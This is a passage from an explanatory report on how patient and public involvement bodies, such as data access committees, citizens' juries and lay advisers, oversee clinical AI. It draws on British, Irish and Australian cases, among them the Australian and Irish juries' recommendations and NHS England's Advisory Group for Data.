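# Patient and public involvement panels as oversight of clinical AI

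## What are patient and public involvement panels, and what could they oversee?

Patient and public involvement (PPI) is the practice of working with patients, carers and members of the public as advisers or decision-makers in health research and health services. Clinical AI is software that learns from patient data to read scans, predict illness or suggest treatment. PPI in clinical AI mostly takes the form of citizens' juries, standing patient panels, and seats for lay people on the committees that control health data. These bodies work alongside the regulators, ethics committees and clinicians who also oversee clinical AI. Some can only offer advice, while others can block a project.

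A company that wants to train a model to read scans needs scans, which hospitals hold. At Barts Health, an NHS trust in east London, the company would apply to a data platform that opened in 2025 and offers de-identified data (records without names and other direct identifiers) from more than two million patient records. Barts Health's launch announcement, *Now live*, lists AI development and imaging research among the supported uses and sets a £2,000 processing fee, plus charges that depend on what the data are worth to the project. The application goes to a data access committee, which decides who may use the data and for what purpose. Barts Health's *Data Access Committee (DAC) Terms of Reference* (2024) requires this committee to rule on any "large-scale or algorithmic use of patient data". Its members, up to sixteen in total, include clinicians, data scientists, privacy staff and two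 public contributors from outside the trust. If neither public contributor can attend, the committee cancels the meeting. A simple majority of those present decides whether a study is feasible, but final approval needs more than half the members, including both public contributors.

In principle, then, two lay people could stop a company from training on those scans. They could also have a say before a company applies, when the trust sets its charges and decides which purposes are acceptable, and later, because the committee may audit projects during and after the work. Barts Health's *Digibook 2025* (2025) lists focus groups and advisory boards as other ways to involve the public. OncoFlow, a company that makes decision-support software for cancer teams, has used the platform to test and refine its models on the trust's breast cancer data.

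Elsewhere, lay people are less directly involved in the decision. OPTIMAM is a database of about 7 million mammogram images from some 470,000 people who attended NHS breast screening. Cancer Research Horizons (2025), the innovation arm of the charity Cancer Research UK, asks companies that want the images to describe their study in both lay and technical terms and to explain how patients might benefit. A steering committee reviews the application. *Public governance of medical artificial intelligence research in the UK* (McKay, Williams and colleagues, 2022) reports that this committee has lay members. Successful companies typically get a three-year licence and generally own any resulting intellectual property.

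In Australia, I-MED, the country's largest diagnostic imaging network, made a similar decision without telling patients or asking for their consent. Between April 2020 and January 2022 it gave just under 30 million patient studies to Annalise.ai, its own joint venture, to train a diagnostic model. The privacy regulator, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), closed its inquiries in July 2025 because I-MED had de-identified the data well enough that they no longer counted as personal information. Carter and Prictor (2024), in *An imaging company gave its patients' X-rays and CT scans*, had noted reports that angry patients were avoiding the company. The regulator had to decide whether anyone could reasonably identify the people in the scans. A lay panel could advise on a separate question, whether those people would have accepted this use of their scans.

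### Involvement, engagement and participation

British health research distinguishes between involvement, engagement and participation. *Briefing notes for researchers* (2021), from the National Institute for Health and Care Research (NIHR), a major public funder, defines involvement as research that members of the public do themselves or jointly with researchers, as opposed to research in which they are only the subjects or the intended beneficiaries. Patients are involved when they help to set research priorities or sit on a project's steering group. Engagement means giving people information about research, for example at a hospital open day. Participation means taking part in a study, such as a clinical trial. The University of Oxford's *Patient and public involvement, engagement and participation definitions*, which restates the terms for the university's researchers, also includes "sharing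 decision-making" in involvement, a standard that many panels do not meet.

The same activity can be involvement or participation, depending on whether researchers want help in shaping the work or want people's answers as data. Barts Health counts focus groups as involvement, whereas NIHR gives a focus group within a study as an example of participation.

A woman whose old mammograms end up in a training set fits none of these categories, because nobody recruited her, informed her or asked for her advice. For people in her position, a panel may be the only place where anyone speaks from the patient's side.

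### Juries, panels and committee seats

A citizens' jury is a representative sample of people with no special knowledge of the subject, who hear expert evidence over several days, deliberate, and give a reasoned answer to a policy question. The Jefferson Center in the United States developed the method in the 1970s. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (2021) describes juries as particularly effective for questions that are mainly about a trade-off between values. A jury usually disbands after it reports.

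A standing patient panel is an ongoing group that meets repeatedly. Hospitals and research programmes consult these panels on everything from leaflets to study design, and the panels generally advise rather than decide. Lay members of a data access committee, by contrast, sit alongside professionals and share in a formal decision. McKay and colleagues found that committees usually had one or two lay members, though one large British committee had nine.

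Some bodies mix these features. The Citizens Council of NICE, the institute that assesses treatments for the NHS, had 30 members who reflected the population of England and Wales, as a jury would. Unlike jurors, they served staggered three-year terms and met twice a year, according to *Patient and public involvement* (McCoy, Warsh and colleagues, 2019).

### Speaking for patients and speaking for the public

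Organisers of a citizens' jury aim for statistical representation, meaning that the group resembles the population in characteristics such as age, sex and ethnicity. They usually sort candidates into categories and draw some from each, which is called stratified selection. Patient panels aim for typical representation, meaning that members share an experience, such as having had breast cancer, with the people they speak for. Neither method fully achieves its aim. In a random sample of twenty people, the margin of error on a percentage is about 22 points either way, so a twelve-to-eight vote is weak evidence of how the country would divide. The jury's value is in the range of views its members hold and the reasons they give. McKay and colleagues cite several studies of patient panels whose members were disproportionately white, older, middle class and well educated.

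The choice between patients and the public matters because they can want different things. In *Disentangling patient and public involvement in healthcare decisions*, Fredriksson and Tritter (2017) describe patients as having a sectional interest, in their own care or that of people like them, and citizens as having a societal one. For example, dialysis patients in a Swedish region might want a unit in every hospital to spare them the travel, while the region's taxpayers might prefer a single unit that costs less to run. The same person can take either role, depending on the question.

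McCoy and colleagues also justify the two kinds of involvement differently. They argue for including patients because they have knowledge that the professionals lack, and members of the public because they are relatively impartial. An Australian study of whether to go on subsidising fertility treatments held separate sessions for women who had been through treatment and for a cross-section of people who had not. There is some evidence that the mix of participants affects the conclusions. McCoy and colleagues cite research on emergency trials that enrol patients without prior consent, in which people with personal experience of a condition were more supportive of such trials for that condition than people without that experience.

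Something similar could well happen with medical AI. People with a rare cancer might be keen to share scans with any company that could detect it earlier, while a cross-section of taxpayers might ask harder questions about price and ownership. Patients with a stigmatised illness, on the other hand, might be more reluctant to share their data than other people if they had a greater fear of being re-identified. Whoever picks the panel therefore has some influence over what it will conclude.

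### Value judgements in the life of an AI tool

A clinical AI tool goes through training, deployment and monitoring. Much of the work at each stage is technical, and lay people have little to add. McCoy and colleagues would exclude the general public from questions such as clinical trial design, where its members have no special expertise. But each stage also involves choices that technical skill cannot settle.

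To train a clinical AI model, someone has to decide whose records the developer may use, whether a company may profit from them and on what terms. *Public perceptions of health data sharing for artificial intelligence research* (2026), a focus group study, describes a decline in British people's willingness to share health data with commercial organisations. Someone also has to decide what the model should look for. A model that reads mammograms could flag every abnormality or only those likely to become dangerous, and the choice determines how many women go through treatment they did not need. Another decision is how much time and money to spend collecting scans from groups that the existing data cover poorly. *Trust, Trustworthiness, and the Future of Medical AI* (2025), based on an expert workshop, recommends involving patients in the design phase to learn what they need and what might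 stop them from trusting the tool.

**Deployment.** A hospital must decide whether to use the tool at all, whether a clinician has to check each result, and what to tell patients. It must also accept or adjust the alert threshold, which looks like a purely technical setting. Most diagnostic models produce a score, and the tool raises an alert when the score passes the threshold. A lower threshold catches more disease but also flags more healthy people. *Addressing Fairness, Bias, and Appropriate Use of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2021) treats the choice of threshold as the ethical step in an otherwise statistical exercise.

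Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10,000 women attend screening and 80 of them have cancer. At a high threshold, the tool finds 64 of the cancers and wrongly recalls 200 healthy women. At a lower threshold, it finds 72 and wrongly recalls 500. The lower threshold finds 8 more cancers but adds 300 false alarms, or about 38 for each extra cancer found. A statistician can calculate that ratio but cannot say whether the trade-off is worthwhile. Women who have lived through a false alarm or a missed cancer know something relevant to that judgement, and so do the taxpayers who fund the extra clinics, in a different way.

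**Monitoring.** Someone has to watch for failures once a tool is in use. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* (2026) warns that tools can fail after deployment, and that overall accuracy can hide systematic failure in particular groups of patients. For example, a tool that is right 95% of the time overall could be right only 70% of the time for a group that makes up 5% of patients. So the hospital has to choose which groups to check separately, how large a gap in accuracy to tolerate, and whether to switch off a tool that helps most patients but fails a few.

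Somebody makes these choices whether or not a panel exists. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* argues that nobody can judge an AI system's performance without first stating the values to judge it by. Values that go unstated are still built into a default threshold or a developer's definition of success. The review *Ethical and social considerations of applying artificial intelligence in healthcare* (2025) argues that the people affected by such trade-offs should settle them by deliberation, instead of leaving them to arbitrary or uninformed choices by engineers.

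### How much say lay people have

The usual way to describe degrees of public power is a ladder that Sherry Arnstein published in 1969, with American urban renewal programmes in mind. Its eight rungs run from manipulation at the bottom, through informing and consultation, to partnership, delegated power and citizen control. Arnstein classed the middle rungs as tokenism, because people on them may speak but have no assurance that anyone will act on what they say. Ocloo and Matthews (2016), in *From tokenism to empowerment*, found that involvement in healthcare was often concentrated at the lower levels, with consultation more common than collaboration. The ladder measures only power, so a committee seat would rank high on it even if the member didn't understand the papers or wasn't representative of patients.

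McKay and colleagues assess public bodies on three criteria that cover what the ladder misses. Inclusion is how well a body represents the diversity of citizens' views. Informed deliberation is whether its members understand medical AI well enough, and for long enough, to discuss it usefully. Influence is whether they can affect the decision.

| | Citizens' juries and similar forums | Standing patient panels | Lay seats on data access committees |
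|---|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | Strong: organisers aim for a cross-section of the public | Moderate: a range of people with a stake, but often not a diverse one | Weak: usually one or two lay members |
| Informed deliberation | Weak: the group disbands before it can learn from results | Strong: members stay and build up knowledge | Strong: members stay, and some already know data governance |
| Influence | Weak: no formal link to the decision | Strong: documented effects on research, and ties to decision-makers | Strong: lay members share in the decision |

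No body is strong on all three, and McKay and colleagues propose linking the bodies. They present the ratings as tendencies drawn from the literature, not as measurements of particular panels. Some of the ratings look generous. Patient panels are rated "strong" for influence partly because decision-makers who know the members feel obliged to report back to them. That obligation is informal, and a new manager could drop it. The influence rating for data access committees reflects formal power, but two lay votes out of sixteen have little influence unless the rules give them extra weight, as they do at Barts.

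The comparison also covers only research that trains AI on medical databases. A data access committee with power over who may train a model could still have no say in whether a hospital buys it or how anyone checks it afterwards.

### A test for any panel

Because so much depends on the particular case, the same five questions apply to each arrangement from here on:

1. What decision could the panel change?
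2. What did the organisers show it?
3. When did they ask?
4. Did the decision-maker have to answer?
5. Can anyone trace a change in a decision, dataset, model or rule to what lay people said?

A panel oversees a clinical AI model only if it can do more than reword the leaflet describing it, and its members need to see the model's thresholds before they can object to them. The panel also needs to be involved early, because once a company has trained its model, advice about whose scans to include comes too late for that version. The UK Standards for Public Involvement, which NIHR recommends to researchers, accordingly include the question of whether the people affected are involved "from the earliest stages".

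The question of whether decision-makers must answer a panel comes from the idea of accountability, which Fredriksson and Tritter describe as an obligation to explain oneself, with consequences if the explanation is inadequate. Few lay panels can impose consequences, but a decision-maker who must reply in writing, with reasons, at least has to read the advice.

Evidence that a panel changed something is the hardest kind to find, and both its presence and its absence can mislead. In a trial of how to talk to surgical patients about AI, *Patient-Centred Communication About AI-Related Information in Perioperative Care* (2026), three advisers with lived experience got technical and promotional wording removed from the patient materials. The change was documented but small, since the public contributors had no authority over the trial's design or its choice of outcomes. A panel that examines a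 good proposal and agrees with it changes nothing, though its members may have done their job well. Distinguishing this from automatic approval requires a record of what the members asked and how they were answered. Barts Health publishes the requests that its committee approves but expects members to keep the discussions confidential, so an outsider cannot tell whether the two public contributors changed any of the requests.

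## What have citizens' juries recommended on medical AI, and who acted on it?

Citizens' juries leave a fuller public record than data access committees that deliberate in confidence. Organisers usually publish the question, the evidence, the votes and the recommendations, so readers can see why jurors asked for what they did. It is harder to find out whether the people who build, buy or regulate clinical AI did anything differently as a result.

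### How a jury works, and who can steer it

Whoever commissions a citizens' jury usually writes the question it answers. In 2023, researchers at the University of Wollongong, with a grant from Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council, set up a national jury on AI. They asked under what circumstances, "if any", Australian health systems should use AI to detect or diagnose disease. The words "if any" left jurors free to reject the technology altogether, but people asked about circumstances tend to supply some, and this jury produced a list of conditions for using AI.

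*How should artificial intelligence be used in Australian health care?* (Carter, Aquino and colleagues, 2024) describes how the Sortition Foundation, a non-profit recruitment agency, recruited jurors by posting invitations to 6,000 randomly chosen households. It excluded people who worked in AI development or in clinical jobs, and anyone who could not speak English in a group. There were replies from 109 eligible people, a response rate of 1.8%. An algorithm drew 31 of them at random, within limits that kept the group close to the Australian population in gender, age, ancestry, education and place of residence. Two dropped out and one replacement joined, leaving a jury of 30. Each juror received A$1,015, and the organisers paid for travel and lent computers to people who needed them.

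Random invitation gives every household the same chance of getting a letter, but some kinds of people are much more likely to answer it. Stratified selection can correct for characteristics that the organisers measure, such as age, but not for an interest in technology or a distrust of doctors unless they ask about those too. The correction was also only approximate, as 11 of the 30 Australian jurors (37%) had a degree, compared with 26% of the population.

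The organisers of two earlier British juries, described in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, tried to deal with this by also measuring opinion. They asked applicants how comfortable they were with fully automated decisions, and aimed for a shortlist whose answers matched those of 2,074 adults in a national survey. This makes a jury less likely to start out unusually keen on AI or unusually hostile to it. But the organisers advertised on a job website and a volunteering website, so their applicants were people already looking for paid or voluntary work.

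Someone has to decide what information a jury receives. The Australian jurors spent fifteen days online before meeting in person. They received a booklet with four case studies and watched four expert videos, each 10 to 15 minutes long, on how AI works, how doctors screen for and diagnose disease, the benefits of AI, and its risks. They sent questions to the experts, and after ten days they listed what they still wanted to know so that the researchers could look for answers. They then met in Sydney for about 18 hours over three days.

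Jurors start with little knowledge of the subject, so the choice of witnesses matters a great deal. The Australian jury's four witnesses were all academics who co-authored the paper reporting its results, and the lead author also led the facilitation. None of the witnesses represented a developer or a patient group. As safeguards, each expert reviewed drafts of the other three experts' videos, and the organisers put the materials online, where critics can check them for bias.

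It is still difficult to tell whether the jurors learned from the witnesses or were steered by them. One witness specialised in evaluating medical tests, and the jury went on to recommend that studies of AI screening tools should reflect real clinical practice and follow standard trial procedures. The recommendation would read the same whether the jurors were right to accept good evidence or were just repeating what they had been taught.

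The British juries kept the roles more separate. A social enterprise, Citizens' Juries CIC, ran them, and three outsiders with no stake in the result checked the materials for bias. The researchers who designed the juries took no part in the qualitative analysis. Some witnesses argued openly for one side and others gave neutral accounts, so jurors knew which witnesses were advocates.

After hearing the evidence, the Sydney jurors deliberated in small groups, which the facilitators kept reshuffling so that jurors would hear a range of views. The jurors listed the questions that might need a recommendation, the research team sorted these into draft categories, and the whole jury settled the final list. Groups of four to seven jurors then drafted the recommendations. The full jury commented, asked for changes and voted. The published report reproduces the jurors' wording with only minor edits.

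The last choice is how many votes a recommendation needs. The Australian organisers required 24, which was 80% of the full jury, or 86% of the 28 jurors who were well enough to attend in Sydney. A high threshold prevents a narrow majority from speaking for the whole group, but it also favours wording that nobody objects to. For example, the jury unanimously called for a guideline on patient rights, but a hospital manager would still have to work out most of its contents.

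### What the Australian jury asked for

The jury made fifteen recommendations. The first two called for a national charter for AI in health care and an independent body to manage it, with a chair who has no ties to the health system or to investors. Jurors also wanted developers to tell the regulator what an AI system is for, what data they trained it on and what its flaws are. They wanted regulators to approve only systems that perform at least as well as current practice, and they wanted compulsory monitoring and reporting once a system is in use. Health workers would have to train on a system before using it with patients.

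The jurors worried about dehumanised care, biased algorithms and the loss of clinical skills, but they still called access to medical AI a universal right of all Australians. They also said patients should be able to decline it. The jury suggested that health services consider free and open source software, partly so that the public rather than private companies would own the technology.

The jurors unanimously supported thirteen of the fifteen recommendations. Two jurors were concerned about extending the right of access to people who were neither citizens nor residents. Another objected to compulsory diversity in training data, making the reasonable technical point that a specialised dataset might serve a minority group better than a mixed one.

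Some of the recommendations are precise enough to apply, but even these leave hard cases open. A rule that AI must perform "equal to or better" does not settle how to judge an AI system that finds more cancers on mammograms but also recalls more healthy women. The jury disbanded after its closing ceremony, so it could not return to questions like this.

The organisers arranged in advance for the Royal Australian and New Zealand College of Radiologists, which trains radiologists and sets their professional standards, to hear the recommendations in person and send every juror a public response. Few juries get such a promise before they start. But the college cannot create a charter or change the rules for approving devices, and no government department made a similar commitment.

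The University of Wollongong's *National Australian Citizens' Jury on Using Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Healthcare* lists two main results. A new consumer panel on AI has 12 members from across the country and is chaired by a health consumer advocate. Stacy Carter, who led the research, was also invited to join the New South Wales health department's AI taskforce and help it implement the recommendations. Both are plausible consequences of the jury, but the panel is another advisory group, and the taskforce seat went to a researcher instead of a juror. The university lists no charter, independent board or changed approval rule.

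### The Irish jury and the government's response

The patient organisation IPPOSI (the Irish Platform for Patient Organisations, Science and Industry) ran the Irish jury in 2024, asking whether Ireland should increase the use of AI in healthcare. It had already run juries on health information and genomics.

IPPOSI recruited its jury by open call. Any adult living in Ireland could apply, according to RTÉ's *Call for independent regulator of AI's role in healthcare* and the broadcaster's earlier coverage. *IPPOSI Citizens' Jury on AI in Healthcare* (Saintraint, 2025) reports that more than 500 people expressed interest and 371 completed a detailed application. An independent process then picked 24 of them at random to match census figures on gender, age, location, ethnicity and education. Followers of a patient organisation are more likely than most people to hear about such a call. The Australian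 mailing reached a broader set of households, but its response rate was tiny, so that jury, like IPPOSI's, consisted of people who were motivated to come forward.

From September to December, the jurors attended six online sessions with expert witnesses and spent a weekend together in Dublin. They agreed 19 recommendations that weekend and another six by online vote. The five options on the ballot were "Love it", "Like it", "Live with it", "Lament it" and "Loathe it", and a recommendation passed if at least 80% of jurors (20 of the 24) chose one of the first three. A proposal could therefore pass with only "Live with it" votes, so it is important to know how the votes split. The jurors could also record dissent. *Shaping the Future of AI in Healthcare* (2025), from iheed, a medical education company that employs one of the jurors, mentions a minority report.

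The jury's central demand was a statutory regulator. According to The Irish Times' *Regulator sought for artificial intelligence in health sector*, the new body would license, set standards for and monitor those who use AI in healthcare, and penalise breaches. A separate independent commissioner would handle complaints from the public. The jury also wanted a national strategy by 2026.

Although the jurors called for a regulator, they supported automatically including people's health data in AI training, as long as people were clearly informed and could opt out. They also backed the early use of low-risk tools under human supervision. They thought patients should have a right to know when AI is involved in their care and, where feasible, to choose diagnosis or treatment without it.

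In February 2025 the jury sent its report and an open letter to the health minister, Jennifer Carroll MacNeill, and the enterprise minister, Peter Burke. The first recorded ministerial answer came on 10 April and appears in *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), from the record of Dáil Éireann, the lower house of parliament. James Geoghegan, a member of the governing Fine Gael party, had asked about the health department's plans for AI without mentioning the jury. Carroll MacNeill replied that the jury's recommendations "will help inform" a new strategy on AI in health, and that IPPOSI was one of many groups the department was involving. In that reply she did not accept or reject any of the 25 recommendations.

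The strategy, *AI for Care*, appeared on 11 March 2026, on time and apparently as the jury had asked. The jury may have affected its contents, but was not the reason Ireland had a strategy. The minister had described it as a commitment in the Programme for Government, the agreement between the governing parties, which they published in January 2025, a month before the jury reported.

The evidence that the jury shaped the strategy's contents is mixed. In *Strategy meets reality*, Ward (2026), who leads health technology at the Irish arm of the consultancy EY, writes that the strategy is "grounded in" the jury's recommendations but gives no example of a passage that came from the jury. Neither gov.ie's press release for the launch, *Minister for Health publishes Ireland’s first national AI for Care Strategy*, nor the minister's answer a week later (Dáil Éireann, 2026) mentions the jury. The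 OECD's *AI for Care* (2026) describes a working group of more than 30 stakeholders, including patient representatives, so people other than the jurors also had input.

The strategy's principles do resemble the jury's. The HSE's *Launch of AI For Care 2026-2030, first national AI strategy for healthcare* (2026), from the body that runs Ireland's public health services, lists six principles, including clear communication about AI, strong oversight and a "human in the loop". The jury had insisted that AI should work alongside humans and never replace them. But these ideas were already common in AI policy, and the minister presented human oversight alongside compliance with the EU AI Act, the European law that regulates AI according to its risks. The right to choose care without AI, a more distinctive request, is not among the six principles.

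Richard Greene, the HSE's chief clinical information officer, is the one personal link between the jury and the strategy. He sat on the jury's independent oversight panel and spoke in support of the strategy when it came out. A senior official who has watched a jury at work can carry its ideas into government without leaving a written record. His role also makes the panel look less independent, because he worked for the organisation the jury was advising.

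On regulation, the government took a different approach from the jury's. The Health Information and Quality Authority's *Draft National Guidance for the Responsible and Safe use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies two existing bodies as the authorities for healthcare under the EU AI Act: the Health Products Regulatory Authority, which already regulates medical devices, and the HSE, which runs the hospitals that will use the AI. In January 2026 the government was still working out how to divide their responsibilities, but giving the HSE a part in enforcement is hard to reconcile with the jury's wish for an independent regulator.

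The law that sets up these arrangements passed the upper house of parliament in July 2026. HIQA says one purpose of the law is to implement the EU rules "without adding national requirements". A licensing regime for healthcare AI like the one the jury proposed would add such a requirement. The government is also setting up a general AI Office to coordinate the regulators of every sector, and appointed its board in August, according to The Irish Times' *Government appoints chairwoman and board of new AI body* (2026).

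HIQA published national guidance on using AI safely in health services on 29 July 2026, the same day as The Irish Times' *Overreliance on AI risks ‘deskilling’ health sector staff, report warns* (2026). HIQA had run its own public consultation and focus groups, and its announcement does not mention the jury. The guidance aims to promote good practice but does not create the licensing and penalties that the jurors wanted.

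The Irish jury received a reply, and the strategy shares some of its language, but the jury's main institutional proposal had not been adopted by late 2026. No published government document compares the 25 recommendations with the decisions and explains each difference.

### Earlier British juries

The two British juries on explainability met in Manchester and Coventry in February 2019, with 18 members each. Over five days they considered whether AI systems should explain their decisions even if that makes the decisions less accurate. The organisers described three imaginary systems. The first explained itself fully but was less accurate than a human expert. The second gave a partial explanation and matched the expert, and the third beat the expert but explained nothing. Jurors chose between them in two medical settings and two others, and the 36 votes fell as follows:

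| Setting | Full explanation, below expert accuracy | Partial explanation, expert accuracy | No explanation, above expert accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Kidney transplant | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Job recruitment | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 |

In medicine, the jurors overwhelmingly preferred accuracy to explanation. A group in Coventry compared a kidney match to winning the lottery, where nobody needs to know the order in which the balls came up. In criminal justice, most jurors wanted at least a partial explanation. The researchers concluded that the public may care less about explanations in healthcare than professionals often assume.

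That finding depends on how the organisers set up the choice. They picked accuracy levels to make the options clearly different, not to match real products, and in every setting a better explanation meant worse accuracy. A hospital therefore can't use the votes to choose between two equally accurate tools when only one provides explanations. Some jurors did value explanations. In the kidney scenario, 13 of the 36 thought it at least fairly important for the patient to receive one, but only three voted for a system that would provide it.

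Holding two juries also allowed a rare check on whether a second group would reach the same verdict. Both juries heard the same presentations and had the same facilitators, and their votes were similar in three of the four settings, including both medical ones. But on recruitment, the Manchester jurors split evenly between the three systems, while 14 of the 18 in Coventry chose the middle one. The Australian and Irish juries were not repeated, so nobody knows which of their recommendations a second group would also have made.

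In another British jury, Ford and colleagues (2020) asked 18 people to spend three days considering whether researchers should be able to use the free text in patients' letters and notes, a source of data for AI. This text contains much of what doctors know about a patient and can reveal more about a person than coded entries such as a diagnosis or a blood pressure reading. The jurors supported sharing medical data for research but were more cautious about free text than about coded data. They were more comfortable with software extracting information in bulk than with people reading the notes. They also wanted patients to know how researchers were using their records and to have a clear way to opt out. Other juries have examined patients' control of their records more directly.

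The most recent British exercise, the Health Foundation's *The public's views on the regulation of AI in health care* (2026), combines a nationally representative poll with a public deliberation across the UK. The deliberation shows what people think once they have had time and information, and the poll can estimate how common an opinion is, which a deliberating group is usually too small to do.

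The charity published its report on 10 September 2026. HSSIB's *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations on safe adoption of AI* (2026) gives the same date for the final recommendations to the government from the UK's National Commission on AI regulation in healthcare. The timing was good for publicity, but the commission could have used the charity's findings only if it had seen them before they were published. From September on, the charity needed to persuade the ministers and regulators who had to decide what to do with the commission's advice.

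### Where the juries agree, and where the question matters

The juries supported medical AI, but with conditions. Australian jurors wanted everyone to have access to it, Irish jurors wanted low-risk tools in use early, and British jurors were willing to accept an unexplained decision if it was more likely to be right. These informed jurors did not try to stop medical AI, but developers can't treat their support as permission, because many products would struggle to meet the conditions.

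Fairness and independent oversight are the conditions that recur most clearly. The Australian and Irish juries both asked for a new body independent of the organisations using AI, and both wanted AI's benefits to reach people equally. Some jurors in the British juries valued explanations as a way to find and correct bias.

Juries outside medicine have made similar demands. Carter and colleagues cite a 29-person British jury on automated decisions in 2018 and a Citizens' Biometrics Council, whose 50 members spent 60 hours on technologies such as facial recognition. Both called for independent evaluation, clear accountability and protection against bias. These may be settled public values, which a government can rely on without convening another jury. Or perhaps almost any group will ask for oversight and fairness after a few days of hearing about the risks of a new technology, in which case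 the recommendations contain little information about medical AI in particular. Both explanations count against holding more juries on very broad questions.

The Irish jury made human oversight a fundamental belief, while the Australian jury addressed it indirectly, through training for clinicians and a patient's right to refuse AI. The British jurors' strong vote for the system that could not explain itself does not necessarily conflict with either position, because their question was about explanation, and a person can want a doctor in charge while caring little about how the software reached its answer. In practice, though, a doctor who cannot see the reasons for a result has less to go on when deciding whether to overrule it. None of these juries had to choose between a more accurate system working alone and a less accurate one under a doctor's supervision, a choice that would have shown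 whether they would give up accuracy to keep human oversight.

The form of the question also affects how useful the answer is. Broad questions let jurors raise issues the organisers did not expect, as the Australians did with open source software, but they also lead jurors to make recommendations that go beyond their evidence. The Australian witnesses and case studies were about screening and diagnosis, but many of the final recommendations were about AI in health care generally. Carter and colleagues acknowledge that different case studies might have led to different judgements. Irish hospitals and their suppliers are now interested in software that writes up consultations, which no case study in the Australian booklet covered.

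A narrow question produces an answer closer to a decision. A regulator can do more with the finding that 31 of 36 people preferred the more accurate stroke system than with a recommendation to keep evaluating AI. But a narrow question also limits jurors to the options the organiser chose. If they are asked to choose between explanation and accuracy, they cannot answer that developers should work harder to provide both.

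### Do decision-makers use the verdicts?

Street and colleagues (2014) systematically reviewed published juries on health topics in *The use of citizens' juries in health policy decision-making*. They found that decision-making bodies had considered few of the juries' rulings. This is a low standard, because a minister who reads a report and rejects all of it has still considered it, but most of the juries in the review were not shown to have met it.

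The review predates all the juries on medical AI, and its method may understate juries' influence. Researchers tend to publish soon after a jury ends, but policy can take years to change, so their papers won't include later effects. However, organisers have a strong incentive to report any effect they see. The Australian and Irish cases fit the review's pattern fairly well, although both juries got the attention of people in government or the health service.

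Juries get better results when the body that needs an answer helps to commission them. Staff at the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, co-wrote the explainability study, whose juries were meant to inform guidance on explaining AI decisions to the people they affect. The regulator published that guidance with the Alan Turing Institute, a national research centre, in 2020. It advises organisations to consider the setting when they decide what to explain, which is consistent with the sharp difference between the medical and criminal justice votes. The jurors' votes could plausibly have influenced the guidance. However, the guidance is not binding, and a hospital can depart from it if it complies with the law in another way.

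The juries on pandemic data sharing are another possible counter-example. In 2021 researchers in Greater Manchester organised three juries of 18 people to examine schemes that the NHS had introduced under emergency rules. The juries' backers included NHSX, which was then the NHS's digital policy unit, and the National Data Guardian, an official who advises on the use of health data. Jurors gave their strongest support to OpenSAFELY, a platform on which researchers can analyse GP records without taking them away. The NHS kept the platform after the emergency ended.

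The jurors favoured that outcome, but this does not prove that they caused it. OpenSAFELY had produced important research on Covid-19 and had influential supporters among scientists, so it might well have survived anyway. The evidence of the juries' influence would be stronger if they had opposed a scheme that the NHS wanted to keep and the NHS had then dropped it. The juries did provide a reason to think that informed members of the public would accept the platform, at a time when officials had to decide which emergency measures to make permanent.

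When a jury has close ties to a decision-maker, the organisation that commissions it can avoid the question it least wants answered, or ask only after it has made up its mind. IPPOSI and the Wollongong researchers were freer to choose their questions, but nobody in government had promised to act on the answers. An independent oversight panel can reduce the risk of a slanted question, as can a written promise, made before the jury meets, to reply to every recommendation with reasons.

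Supporters of juries can fairly object that adoption is too narrow a measure. A jury may change what journalists, professionals and politicians talk about, and those people may later influence policy in ways that nobody records. There is some evidence of this from Ireland, where national media reported the call for a regulator and Medical Independent's *Regulation for AI in healthcare required sooner rather than later* (2025) used the jury's report to argue for regulation to an audience of doctors. The British votes on explainability gave professionals a reason to question their assumptions about what patients want.

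This is a real benefit but a weak form of oversight. A newspaper article cannot stop a hospital from buying a poor tool, and a government can welcome a debate without changing its plans. A jury's contribution is also hard to separate from that of other news about AI at the time.

In June 2026, James Geoghegan, who had also asked the parliamentary questions about AI in health, called for a national Citizens' Assembly on AI and digital technology. Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) presents the assembly as a way to prepare the country for the future. It would use much the same method as IPPOSI's jury, but the state would convene it. In past Irish assemblies, parliament set the question and the government undertook to respond to each recommendation, a commitment the 24 jurors on medical AI did not have.

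## What power do lay members have on data access committees?

Lay members of a data access committee are in the meeting when it considers a request for patient records, so they have a better chance of affecting the outcome than a citizens' jury, which depends on somebody with authority reading its report. How much better depends on whether the committee makes the decision or only advises.

NHS England holds national datasets such as records of hospital admissions, and its Advisory Group for Data (AGD) looks at the more difficult requests to use them. On 11 June 2026 it considered one from the University of Oxford, whose DART project uses AI to improve care for people with chest diseases. The university already had a data sharing agreement and wanted to add more patients. Two companies, Optellum and GE Healthcare, were involved in processing the data. According to the minutes, *Advisory Group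 for Data (AGD)* (2026), the group advised against releasing any more data. One of the nine members present for the item was a lay adviser.

### From application to decision

Staff at NHS England's Data Access Request Service first check an applicant's request against published standards, including one on data minimisation (asking for no more data than the work needs) and one on commercial purposes. If the project would use confidential information without patients' consent, the applicant also needs legal support through a separate body, the Confidentiality Advisory Group (CAG).

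The Secretary of State for Health and Social Care's *NHS England's protection of patient data* (2023), guidance that NHS England must take into account, reserves AGD's collective attention mainly for complex, novel or contentious requests. Staff can handle a routine request without sending it to AGD if it falls under a precedent the group has already examined. In *A new chapter for the Advisory Group for Data*, AGD's chair, Jon Fistein, points out that a single good precedent shapes many later decisions. A lay adviser who improves a precedent may therefore have more effect than one who objects to a particular project, though the effect would be almost impossible to trace.

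NHS England's staff choose which questions to put to the group, but members can also raise their own points. On DART, staff asked about the number of patients, who controlled the data, the companies' role, and whether the project had informed and involved the public well enough. Members raised the most serious issue themselves, which was that the papers were inconsistent about whether Oxford's current work already included developing an algorithm. If it did, the university was in breach of its existing agreement, so the group asked NHS England to clear this up urgently.

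Staff receive a summary when the meeting ends and discuss it the next day with a representative of the senior information risk owner (SIRO), the executive responsible for information risk. AGD is accountable to the SIRO. NHS England then decides whether to approve the request and, if it does, publishes the details in a register of data uses. Under the guidance, NHS England is expected to ask for the group's advice but does not have to follow it.

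Members sometimes give their advice after the decision has been made. At the June meeting, they heard about three approvals that the SIRO had given in March, including one that let the Department for Transport see identifiable postcodes. The group supported all three but could not have prevented them.

### Who sits on AGD, and who has to turn up

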